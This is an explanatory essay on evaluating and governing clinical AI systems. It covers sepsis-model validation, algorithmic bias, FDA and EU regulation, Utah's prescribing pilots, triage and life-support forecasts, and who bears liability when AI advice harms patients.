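External validation can expose a weak model before hospitals rely on it, but one favourable result elsewhere isn't enough, because results can vary widely between tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first Epic sepsis model gave AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

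*Transforming sepsis management* attributes such variation to differences in patients, medical practice and data quality. Results also depend on how common sepsis is and how researchers define it. For example, one hospital might measure lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis, in nearly everyone, while another measures it only when a doctor is worried. At the second hospital, having a lactate result at all is a warning sign. A model that learned this pattern would give misleading scores at the first hospital.

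Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, which each hospital trains on its own records. This is harder to follow than a weighted sum but seems to work much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, of which only a small share were correct. The study recommends that every hospital using the model test it locally and plan how staff will handle false alarms.

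A hospital can do this without risk to patients by running the system silently, so that it produces scores but nobody on the wards sees them. Staff later compare the scores with what happened. To estimate a sensitivity of about 33% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.33 \times 0.67}{0.05^2} \approx 340$$

cases of sepsis. At Michigan's rate, that means about 5,150 stays. A large hospital could collect them within months, but a small rural one might need years and would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals. Many hospitals do no such test. Sánchez searched for studies from Latin America, where hospitals usually import these tools without evaluating them locally, and found none that met the review's criteria.

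Silent testing also avoids a distortion that appears once staff respond to the alarms. A patient who gets antibiotics early may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The alarm will then count as false even if it helped doctors prevent sepsis, which could make the model look inaccurate.

Many researchers judge a sepsis model by the highest score each patient reached. If the model produces a score every hour, a patient who stays five days gets 120 of them, and a single high one may be enough to count as a success, even if it came too late to be useful. A nurse needs to know how likely the current alarm is to be right and whether there is still time to act on it, which this method doesn't measure.

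### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A system can pass an accuracy test in every hospital and still do harm if it predicts the wrong quantity. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found an example in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as additional nursing support and appointments. The developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more.

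Sicker people generally cost more, but the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, and one will cost \$8,000 next year and the other \$6,200. The algorithm is right to predict a lower cost for the second patient, but a hospital that treats the prediction as a measure of illness will wrongly conclude that this patient needs less help.

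Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for the programme had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so neither a list of its inputs nor an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed the fault. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the developer to have the algorithm predict a combination of cost and health.

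The remedy required someone to ask what the algorithm predicted and then compare its scores with a direct measure of illness in each group. Nobody had to follow the algorithm's computation. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor exactly which outcome the system was trained to predict, as well as how accurate it is.

Measuring accuracy separately for each patient group takes a lot of data. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and gets sepsis at the same rate as everyone else, the hospital would need about 103,000 stays to find 340 cases in that group. Few hospitals could do this alone. Regulators or large health systems could more easily pool the records. Until someone does, a hospital should admit that it doesn't know how well the system works for those patients.

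### Whether patients do better

A hospital can know how often an alarm is right without knowing whether it helps. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Multiplying that figure by the hours of warning doesn't give the number of lives the alarm will save, because early warning saves no time if the doctor has already started treatment, as had usually happened in Michigan.

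Only a trial can answer the question. For an alarm, it usually makes sense to randomize wards or hospitals instead of patients, because a nurse who responds to one patient's alarm may also start watching the others more closely. Sánchez mentions a "stepped-wedge" trial at four stroke centres. In this design, every site begins without the software, then the sites start using it one at a time in random order. Researchers can compare each site with its own earlier results and with sites that haven't started yet. A sepsis trial would need to count deaths, organ failure and unnecessary antibiotics.

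Such trials have to be large. Suppose 15% of patients with sepsis die, and a good alarm would reduce this to 13.5%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.15\times0.85+0.135\times0.865)}{0.015^2} \approx 8{,}500$$

patients with sepsis, or about 129,000 hospital stays. Randomizing wards instead of individuals would raise the number further. Trials of this size are possible, as the Swedish mammography trial showed, but nobody could run one for every software update.

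Waiting for evidence can also harm patients. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. If a system would prevent some of those errors, patients go without its help while it is tested, which is a good reason not to demand the same evidence for every system. A tool that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to investigate could reasonably go into use after a silent local test, with a trial running alongside. The case for finishing the trial first is much stronger when a system will decide without a clinician and a mistake could kill someone before anyone notices. The Epic alarm also suggests that a hospital that skips the tests may gain very little for its patients.

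### Monitoring the system and switching it off

Even a well-tested system can perform worse over time without changing, because the patients, diseases and laboratory machines around it change. This is called drift. Sánchez notes that doctors and nurses did not detect the sepsis model's poor performance during routine use.

Some monitoring takes little work because the hospital only has to count alarms, not find out who had sepsis. If a hospital has 1,000 stays a month and the alarm normally goes off in 181 of them, chance alone will usually keep the monthly figure between about 157 and 205. A month with 230 means that something has changed. But a stable number of alarms doesn't prove that the model is still flagging the right people. To check that, staff have to review a random sample of records, including those of patients who set off no alarm.

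The hospital should test again whenever the vendor changes the model, because good results for one version may not hold for the next. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model share a name and a purpose, but they work differently, so the poor results of the first are little evidence of how well the second performs.

Before a hospital starts using a system, it should also decide under what conditions it would stop, and who has the authority to make that decision. It could, for instance, suspend an alarm if its sensitivity fell below 60% in two consecutive audits. Without a limit agreed in advance, people who have spent money on a system and reorganised their work around it will find reasons to keep it. The hospital also needs enough staff who can do the work without the system, or it won't be able to withdraw the system even when it knows it is failing.

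### What the American regulator reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Exempt software can't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must use ordinary medical information and give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to "independently review the basis" for them rather than rely primarily on the software.

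A system that reads scans, such as a pancreatic cancer detector, can therefore never qualify, but a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses to a doctor might. If it does, the developer can sell it without the FDA's permission, and the doctor's judgment replaces the regulator's. The experiments in which clinicians followed planted errors are a reason to worry about relying on the doctor's judgment in this way.

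The FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language what the software is for, which information it needs, how it was developed, what data it was trained on and how well it did in testing. The software should also alert the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unusual. A developer could provide all of this for a model whose computation nobody can follow.

The FDA wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. One of its examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites that suggests follow-up after a mammogram report. The FDA would regulate it as a device because the doctor can't find out which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A method such as SHAP, which estimates each variable's influence after the fact, might identify those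 variables without showing whether the recommendation was right.

In January 2026, FDA relaxed its position on software that gives one specific answer. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions that weren't in the law and that held back useful software. FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to be outside the exemption, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

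The developer presumably has to judge, when designing the software, whether only one option will be appropriate. This is reasonable for a routine choice on which guidelines agree, but it would not cover software that gave a single recommendation for the 75-year-old with the small lung clot, because doctors could reasonably treat that patient in more than one way.

FDA has kept its limit on urgent decisions. It doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions exempt, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis, and it says that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, which the experiment with pathologists partly supports. FDA gives no number of hours at which a decision becomes urgent, but it pairs some of its examples:

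| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicting future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same information |
| Recommending a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommending care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

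Under FDA's guidance, software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is a regulated device. That would include a product like Epic's, although guidance doesn't bind developers as a statute does. The guidance only sorts products into those that FDA will review and those that it won't. It doesn't set out how accurate a regulated product must be, or require a hospital to test one before using it.

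### Screening eyes without a doctor

IDx-DR, which FDA authorised in 2018, is a clearer example of what the agency has accepted for an autonomous system. The system photographs the back of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The clinic receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year, and no specialist has to look at the photographs first.

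The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes in ordinary primary care clinics. Its designers had agreed with FDA beforehand that sensitivity should exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. An independent centre graded more detailed images to provide the correct answers, and the clinic staff who photographed the patients' eyes had never done so before. The trial therefore tested the system under the conditions in which it would be used, which many developers of medical AI systems have not done.

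The study did not measure whether patients kept their sight. The case for using the system depends on older evidence that treating retinopathy early prevents blindness, and on what happens after each kind of error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs a specialist. The system would find about 87 of them and refer about 84 other people unnecessarily. A specialist examines everyone the system refers, so false alarms take time and cause worry but seldom lead to treatment. The system would also clear about 829 people, about 13 of them wrongly.

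Those 13 people should have another test a year later, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for this to help. Untreated sepsis can kill a patient by the next morning, so a sensitivity acceptable for eye screening would be alarming in a system that diagnosed sepsis without a doctor.

Repeating the screening every year protects people less if the system keeps missing the same people. If its errors were independent from year to year, it would miss only 1.6% of people with the disease twice in a row ($0.128^2$). If it missed people because of some lasting feature of their eyes, it could miss nearly all of the same 12.8% again. A trial that photographs each person only once can't distinguish these two cases, so clinics need to follow the people the system clears.

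### What 250 prescriptions can show

Utah instead has the system begin work under close supervision and gain independence as it builds a record. Doctronic's renewals and Nolla's acne prescriptions both began this way.

Staged review is sensible, but the early stages are too short to show that rare errors are rare. Suppose the physician who checks Doctronic's first 250 renewals in a class of drug finds no serious error. The true error rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which a clean run of 250 would happen 5% of the time:

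$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{250} = 1.2\%$$

At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. If physicians check 100 renewals, the number in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, and find no serious errors, they can rule out only error rates above about 3%. If they check 500 and find none, they can rule out rates above 0.6%. To be equally confident that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 without finding any.

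Later sampling adds to the evidence, but more slowly and after patients have taken the drugs. If 10,000 renewals included ten dangerous ones and reviewers checked only one in ten, as Doctronic's terms eventually allow, they would have a 35% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones ($0.9^{10}$). Random sampling works well for common mistakes, but to find rare and serious ones Utah would also need to look for harm directly, such as by checking whether patients with automated renewals go to hospital more often than similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

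The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. Someone who approves hundreds of correct renewals may stop looking closely, and a clean record would then partly reflect the reviewer's inattention. Utah could test for this by inserting a few deliberately wrong renewals and counting how many the physician catches, provided that none are sent to a pharmacy.

Utah's medical board objected to the Doctronic pilot before any renewals had gone out unsupervised, so the dispute is partly about who should decide when supervision can end. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that Utah and Doctronic regard prescribing as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate through licensing. This seems to strengthen the board's position, because if prescribing software is practising medicine, the board that deals with doctors' licensing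 has a good claim to be heard.

It is also unclear whether a state can authorise such a system without federal approval. The FDA has not commented on the Utah pilot, but its guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and the exemption for decision support doesn't cover software that replaces a professional's judgment. A bill still in committee in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. Someone thought the bill was necessary, which, as Penn LDI points out, suggests that the law is at least unsettled.

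### A licence for software

Some physicians and policy researchers think that neither device approval nor a one-off state agreement suits systems with broad abilities. Eric Bressman, who co-chairs a working group on AI in medicine at Penn LDI, and his co-authors proposed licensing such systems much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Penn LDI's summary of their reasoning, the FDA's approval process works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product may do many things, and one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and others add plug-ins, so nobody is clearly accountable for the whole.

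Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have endorsed licensing AI systems in JAMA. According to Penn LDI, they think licensing is particularly important for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without human supervision. Wachter and Emanuel both support licensing even though they disagree about how much doctors add to a capable system. Someone can favour it whether they expect autonomous AI to be common soon or want to slow it down.

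Unlike a single approval, a licence can limit the holder to certain kinds of work, require supervision at first, expire unless the holder passes further tests, and be suspended. Utah's pilots already resemble this, with a narrow scope of practice and a period of supervision. A licensing body could base the length of that period on the error rate it was willing to accept, instead of choosing a round number.

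An examination is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a doctor. It can test only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but it is still informative because someone who can answer hard questions about pneumonia has nearly always learned the easy things as well. An AI system may do very well on an examination and then fail at a task that any medical student could manage, as the gap between multiple-choice scores and results on SCT-Bench suggests. A licensing test for software would therefore have to cover far more of the actual work.

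A company can also replace the model behind a product overnight, so the licence would have to apply to a particular version, with new tests after any substantial change. A licensed system could make the same mistake on the same day in every clinic that uses it, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. This is a reason to limit how many patients a newly licensed system treats, however well it has done in testing.

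### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act concentrates on people's ability to oversee a system. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 14 (reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", monitor it for faults, and remain aware of automation bias.

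None of this requires a doctor to follow the computation. A hospital could learn a system's limitations, including where it does badly, from good tests. The article also doesn't seem to require a person to approve each decision, since the measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate". An autonomous screening system might comply if trained staff monitored its results and could stop it.

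The duty about automation bias is probably the weakest part. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the burden on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily show that a radiologist was unaware of the bias. The experiments support their criticism, since planted errors misled even physicians with AI training. A hospital can do more to reduce the bias by changing when doctors see the output, or how many cases they must read in an hour, than by reminding them of it.

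These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late. The Omnibus was published in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). High-risk systems on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

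Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline will cover systems intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities. The exemption lets hospitals keep tools they depend on, but it also gives companies a reason not to improve old models.

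The same amendment weakened the duty to train staff. The Act had required companies and institutions that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, a duty that a hospital could meet more easily.

Medical devices may yet avoid most of the Act's requirements. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, AI devices would formally remain within the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could introduce specific rules for them later. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council declined to make this change in the Omnibus. But the separate reform is still advancing. Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early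 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes that position as largely keeping the Commission's proposal.

Supporters of the reform can argue that device law already requires evidence of safety, and that a second set of requirements adds paperwork without protecting anyone. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, responded to the committee's vote by warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable because device law was not written to address automation bias or frequent model updates. A European hospital that buys an AI system in 2027 would be unwise to count on the oversight duties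 taking effect in August 2028. It can write the most useful protections into its contract, including a silent test on its own patients, notice of every change to the model and the right to switch the system off.

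## Are there life-and-death decisions a machine should not make, and who answers for the harm?

A contract can give a hospital the right to switch a system off, but it can't settle which decisions the hospital should hand over. Most of the tests a system has to pass measure its predictions of how likely something is. To turn a prediction into a decision, someone also has to judge how bad each possible mistake would be.

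### From a probability to a treatment

For premature babies who might develop sepsis, early antibiotics do more good than harm on average once the risk of infection passes $H/(H+B)$, where $B$ is the benefit of treating an infected baby and $H$ is the harm of treating an uninfected one. If $B$ is nine times $H$, this threshold is 10%. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the formula in 1975. Researchers can measure part of $B$ and $H$, such as how many infected babies die without early treatment and how often the drugs damage a baby's hearing, but whoever sets the threshold also has to judge how many cases of damaged hearing are as bad as one death, which research can't show.

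Software can hide it. Suppose a developer trains a network with a rule that counts each missed infection nine times as heavily as each false alarm. If the training works well, a baby whose true risk is $p$ gets the score

$$s = \frac{9p}{9p + (1-p)}$$

The software recommends antibiotics for babies who score above 0.5, which corresponds to a 10% risk. That threshold is now part of the network's weights, and the doctor sees only the recommendation. Showing the doctor the score as well could make things worse, because a baby with a 25% risk scores 0.75, which a doctor could easily read as a 75% risk.

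The developer could disclose the number nine, and a hospital that disagreed with it could convert the scores back into risks. Neither is possible when a system learns to recommend treatments from doctors' past choices. Those choices also reflect judgments about which harms matter most, but nobody wrote those judgments down as a number.

### Treatment rankings with values built in

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system from the 2010s that ranked cancer treatments, learned from data gathered at a single New York hospital. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (de Boer and Kudina, 2022) reports that oncologists in Taiwan noticed its recommendations followed American prescribing. Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses, to limit side effects. The American doses may have reflected a greater willingness to accept side effects for a better chance of controlling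 the cancer, rather than a mistake. De Boer and Kudina point out that even someone who can find out which values went into such a system can't be certain how those values affect a particular output.

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used Watson to argue more generally that ranking treatments by how long patients survive assumes that survival matters most. Some patients would give up months of life to avoid severe side effects or to stay at home. She warned that if the ranking is fixed and patients don't know what it is based on, medicine could return to a time when doctors decided what was good for their patients.

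Suppose one treatment gives a patient 24 months of life with severe side effects, and another gives 18 months with mild ones. A system that only counts months ranks the first treatment higher. But the patient might value a month with severe side effects at 0.6 of a healthy month, and a month with mild ones at 0.9. The first treatment would then be worth 14.4 healthy months and the second 16.2, so the patient would prefer the second even while agreeing with the system's forecasts.

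McDougall accepted a role for machines in treatment decisions but wanted them to be "value-flexible", asking about a patient's goals and ranking the options accordingly. Such a system might serve patients better than a hurried doctor who never asks. In a reply, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that she had blurred the difference between giving advice and making a decision, since a doctor and patient can still reject a ranking. Even so, the experiments on automation bias suggest that the top-ranked option will have an advantage. The patient also needs to know that the ranking contains a value judgment in order to reject it.

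### Who gets the bed and who gets the liver

A patient who chooses between cancer treatments can apply their own values. When several people need the same intensive-care bed, no patient's values can settle who gets it, and the hospital needs a rule. Here are three imaginary patients, with forecasts that everyone accepts:

| Patient's age | Chance of surviving without the bed | Chance of surviving with it | Years of life left if they survive |
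|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 80% | 90% | 45 |
| 60 | 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 78 | 5% | 50% | 8 |

If the bed should go to the patient most likely to survive with it, the 35-year-old gets it. If the aim is to save the most lives, it should go to the 78-year-old, whose chance of survival rises by 45 percentage points. If the aim is to save the most years of life, it should go to the 60-year-old, who gains an average of 8 years ($0.40 \times 20$), compared with 4.5 for the 35-year-old and 3.6 for the 78-year-old. A more accurate system would improve the numbers in the table but would not help anyone choose among these aims.

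During the Covid pandemic, many American states had emergency plans that ranked patients for ventilators partly by their SOFA score, a simple sum of points for the failure of six organ systems. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues reported in 2021 that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, which could have moved them down the queue. The score includes kidney function, so a patient with long-standing kidney disease gets extra points even if the new illness hasn't damaged the kidneys. Anyone can find this problem by reading the scoring sheet, but with an opaque triage system, researchers would have to look for it by comparing predicted with actual deaths in each group.

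Since 2018, Britain has used an algorithm to choose which patients are offered livers from deceased donors. It estimates how long each patient would live with and without the liver, and generally favours the patient with the largest difference. But it counts only the first five years of survival. Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas argued in 2024 that this cap works against younger patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 10 with. The transplant would add 26 years to the younger patient's life and 9 to the older patient's. With the cap, the younger patient's benefit is $5-4=1$ year, the older patient's is $5-1=4$, and the liver goes to the older patient.

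The cap can be reasonably defended, because forecasts beyond five years are uncertain and the 65-year-old will die soon without this liver, while the 30-year-old has time to wait for another. But new and more urgent patients keep joining the list, so a young patient could be passed over repeatedly until they are too ill for surgery. Doctors, patients and the public should decide how to balance these risks, and they could discuss it because outsiders could find out how the formula worked. An opaque replacement could favour older patients in a similar way. Auditors might detect this by entering invented patients who differed only in age, but only if they thought to run that test.

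### A forecast that makes itself come true

A decision to withdraw life support often rests on a forecast that the patient will die or never regain consciousness. In 2018, Ming Song, Yi Yang and colleagues published a model that predicts whether patients with long-lasting disorders of consciousness will regain consciousness within a year. It combines brain scans with clinical information such as the cause of the injury, and its predictions were correct about 88% of the time on three sets of patients.

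Suppose 40 of 100 unconscious patients would recover consciousness if kept on life support, and a model predicts correctly for 88% of those 40 and 88% of the other 60. It would predict no recovery for about 58 patients, about 5 of whom would have recovered. If doctors withdrew life support from all 58, those 5 would die because of the model's errors, and nobody could identify them afterwards.

A system can even appear to improve by causing such deaths. Suppose it predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die, and 80 of them would die even with full care. If doctors believe the forecast and withdraw care from everyone, all 100 die, and the forecast looks perfect. The 20 patients who could have lived appear in the records as correct predictions. If doctors withdraw care from a share $w$ of the patients, chosen without regard to who would have lived, the share who die is

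$$w + (1-w) \times 0.80$$

When care is withdrawn from half of these patients, the forecast appears to be right 90% of the time. If the developer then retrains the system on these records, it will learn a higher death rate than patients like these would have with full care, and its next forecasts will give them a lower chance of survival.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients after a hospital starts using it and still accurately distinguish those who will die from those who will live. It also shows that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then using it hasn't changed those outcomes. Hospitals should therefore record the probabilities, and not just "will die" or "will live". If the death rate among patients given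 an 80% chance of dying rises to 100%, one possible explanation is that doctors are giving up on them.

Doctors' forecasts can do the same harm. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied North American patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and whose doctors withdrew life support within 72 hours because they expected severe brain damage. They estimated that 26% of these patients would have survived if doctors had continued treatment. That would mean about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, including nearly 1,500 people who might have recovered well enough to function. A machine that made fewer of these mistakes would save lives. But if its developers trained it on records of such patients, it would learn to treat the doctors' pessimism as a fact about brain injury.

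If doctors never see the system's forecasts, the forecasts can't influence care, but the doctors may see the same bad brain scan and withdraw care because of it. Better evidence comes from places where doctors seldom withdraw life support, or from studies in which they agree to continue treatment for a set period. Even those studies can't show what would have happened to a patient whose treatment stopped after that period if it had continued.

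### The case for keeping a person in charge

Some people think a person should make these decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately, partly because a person can be held accountable. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) argues that care includes answerability, meaning that someone can be held responsible for how they interpret and meet a patient's needs. A machine can imitate concern but can't be answerable in this way. Wagner writes about systems that talk with patients, such as chatbots that check on people after they leave hospital, and sets aside software that reads scans, so his argument applies more readily to a conversation with a family about ending life support than to calculating a triage score.

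Another reason is respect. A family may accept that a patient has no realistic chance, but still want to hear it from someone who has considered that particular patient and could change their own mind. Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients want to know when AI is used, want it to support rather than replace clinicians, and want clear accountability when things go wrong, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

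People also need a way to contest a decision. A daughter may know that her father, whose record describes him as frail, was walking five miles a day until last week. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed because the person consented, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. That case was about loans, but a court could take the same view of a triage score that doctors nearly always followed.

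The main argument for letting a machine decide is that more patients could die if humans do. If a committee's choices would save 600 of 1,000 patients and a machine's would save 620, keeping the committee means 20 more people die. Their families can't complain, because nobody will ever know who they were. Anyone who defends the committee has to explain to people who might one day need a bed why accountability justifies those deaths. Committees can also be tired, inconsistent or prejudiced. Hospitals adopted triage scores partly to limit bedside doctors' discretion.

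When beds or organs are scarce, defenders of human judgment can get much of what they want without having a person choose each patient. People can debate the rule in public, a machine can apply it, and a clinician can hear appeals. Appeals limited to missing or mistaken facts, such as the father's daily walks, would do little damage to the machine's accuracy. An official who could overrule the machine on instinct would be more likely to make its decisions worse.

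The case for reserving the decision for people seems much stronger when it is about withdrawing life support. The decision depends on what this patient would have wanted, which doctors may have to learn from the family. The patient can't be brought back if the forecast was wrong, and the forecast is unusually hard to test. Doctors can often wait a few days, at least when no one else needs the bed. A machine's forecast can still be part of the discussion, particularly if it suggests that the doctors are too pessimistic.

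Machines should be allowed to make some life-and-death decisions. An implanted defibrillator decides when to shock a failing heart, and a patient who had to wait for a doctor's approval would die. The patient agreed to the device beforehand, no one disputes the aim, and delay is more dangerous than a mistaken shock. Decisions with these features are much easier to delegate than a decision to stop treatment.

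### When nobody seems to be to blame

If a delegated decision kills someone, it may be hard to find a person who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. But a learning machine acts on patterns it has learned from experience, and it may keep learning after it is sold. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour, so Matthias thought that neither could fairly be blamed. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

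Many medical systems only partly fit this description, because their developers freeze them before sale. Nobody can predict what an opaque network will conclude about the next patient, even when it is frozen, but developers and hospitals can often predict how many patients it will be wrong about. The eye-screening system IDx-DR, for example, can be expected to miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. The company that sells it and the clinic that relies on it can't know which 13, but they can answer for accepting that rate and for arranging another test a year later. We judge drug companies in much the same way when a medicine has a known but rare fatal side effect.

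This reply puts most of the responsibility on developers and hospitals. It doesn't cover an error that careful testing could not have revealed, but medicine has always had accidents that were nobody's fault. A developer that skipped the tests is not excused by not knowing about an error they would have revealed.

Another reply is that the clinician who approved the decision is responsible, which is fair only if they had a reasonable chance of noticing the mistake. The British mammogram readers were experienced professionals, yet they found only 39% of the cancers that the software had missed. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a product they don't control. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites,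 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. When two patients need one ventilator, any choice leaves someone to die, and whoever makes it may carry that burden for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare them. This argument has some appeal when applied to a nurse or doctor in the middle of a disaster. It is less appealing when applied to the officials who decided how many ventilators to buy and which patients the machine should favour, because they had time to think and should have to defend their choices.

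People also want more than blame after a death. A hospital can make someone responsible for investigating, explaining to the family what happened and changing how the system is used, even if that person did nothing wrong. Patients and families may also need money, and courts decide who must pay it.

### Following the advice or rejecting it

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, gave English lawyers some guidance in a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. Courts have had little other guidance. Few cases had reached them by then, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

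The taskforce concluded that an AI system cannot be liable because the law does not recognise it as a person. For the same reason, a hospital can't be vicariously liable for the system the way it can for an employee, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. The hospital can still be liable for an employee who uses the system carelessly.

The courts would judge that employee by the ordinary rules of negligence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* traces these rules to two cases. In Bolam (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because doctors had not restrained him or given him a muscle relaxant. The court held that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In Bolitho (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical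 basis. A doctor who followed or rejected an AI system's advice would therefore need to show that responsible doctors could have done the same, and that their reasons made sense.

Doctors are open to criticism whether they follow an AI system's advice or reject it. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes an imaginary 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, her GP follows the advice, and a week later she is in intensive care with a bleeding gut. She sues the GP. If the system had been right to recommend a higher dose and the GP had refused, she might have had a stroke and sued for that.

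In the society's other example, an AI system finds nothing wrong on a man's chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured, also misses an abnormality that should have led to further tests, and the man dies of lung cancer. The radiologist would probably face a claim even without the software, because a competent reader should have investigated the abnormality. The society thinks the developer should share the liability. The society has an interest in this outcome, since it helps pay for claims against its members, but the developer is also the only party who could have fixed the software.

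*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay jurors in U.S. experiments were more likely to hold physicians liable if the physicians had rejected an AI recommendation. Doctors who assume that rejecting the machine is legally safer may therefore be wrong. If they learn of this, fear of being sued could add to automation bias.

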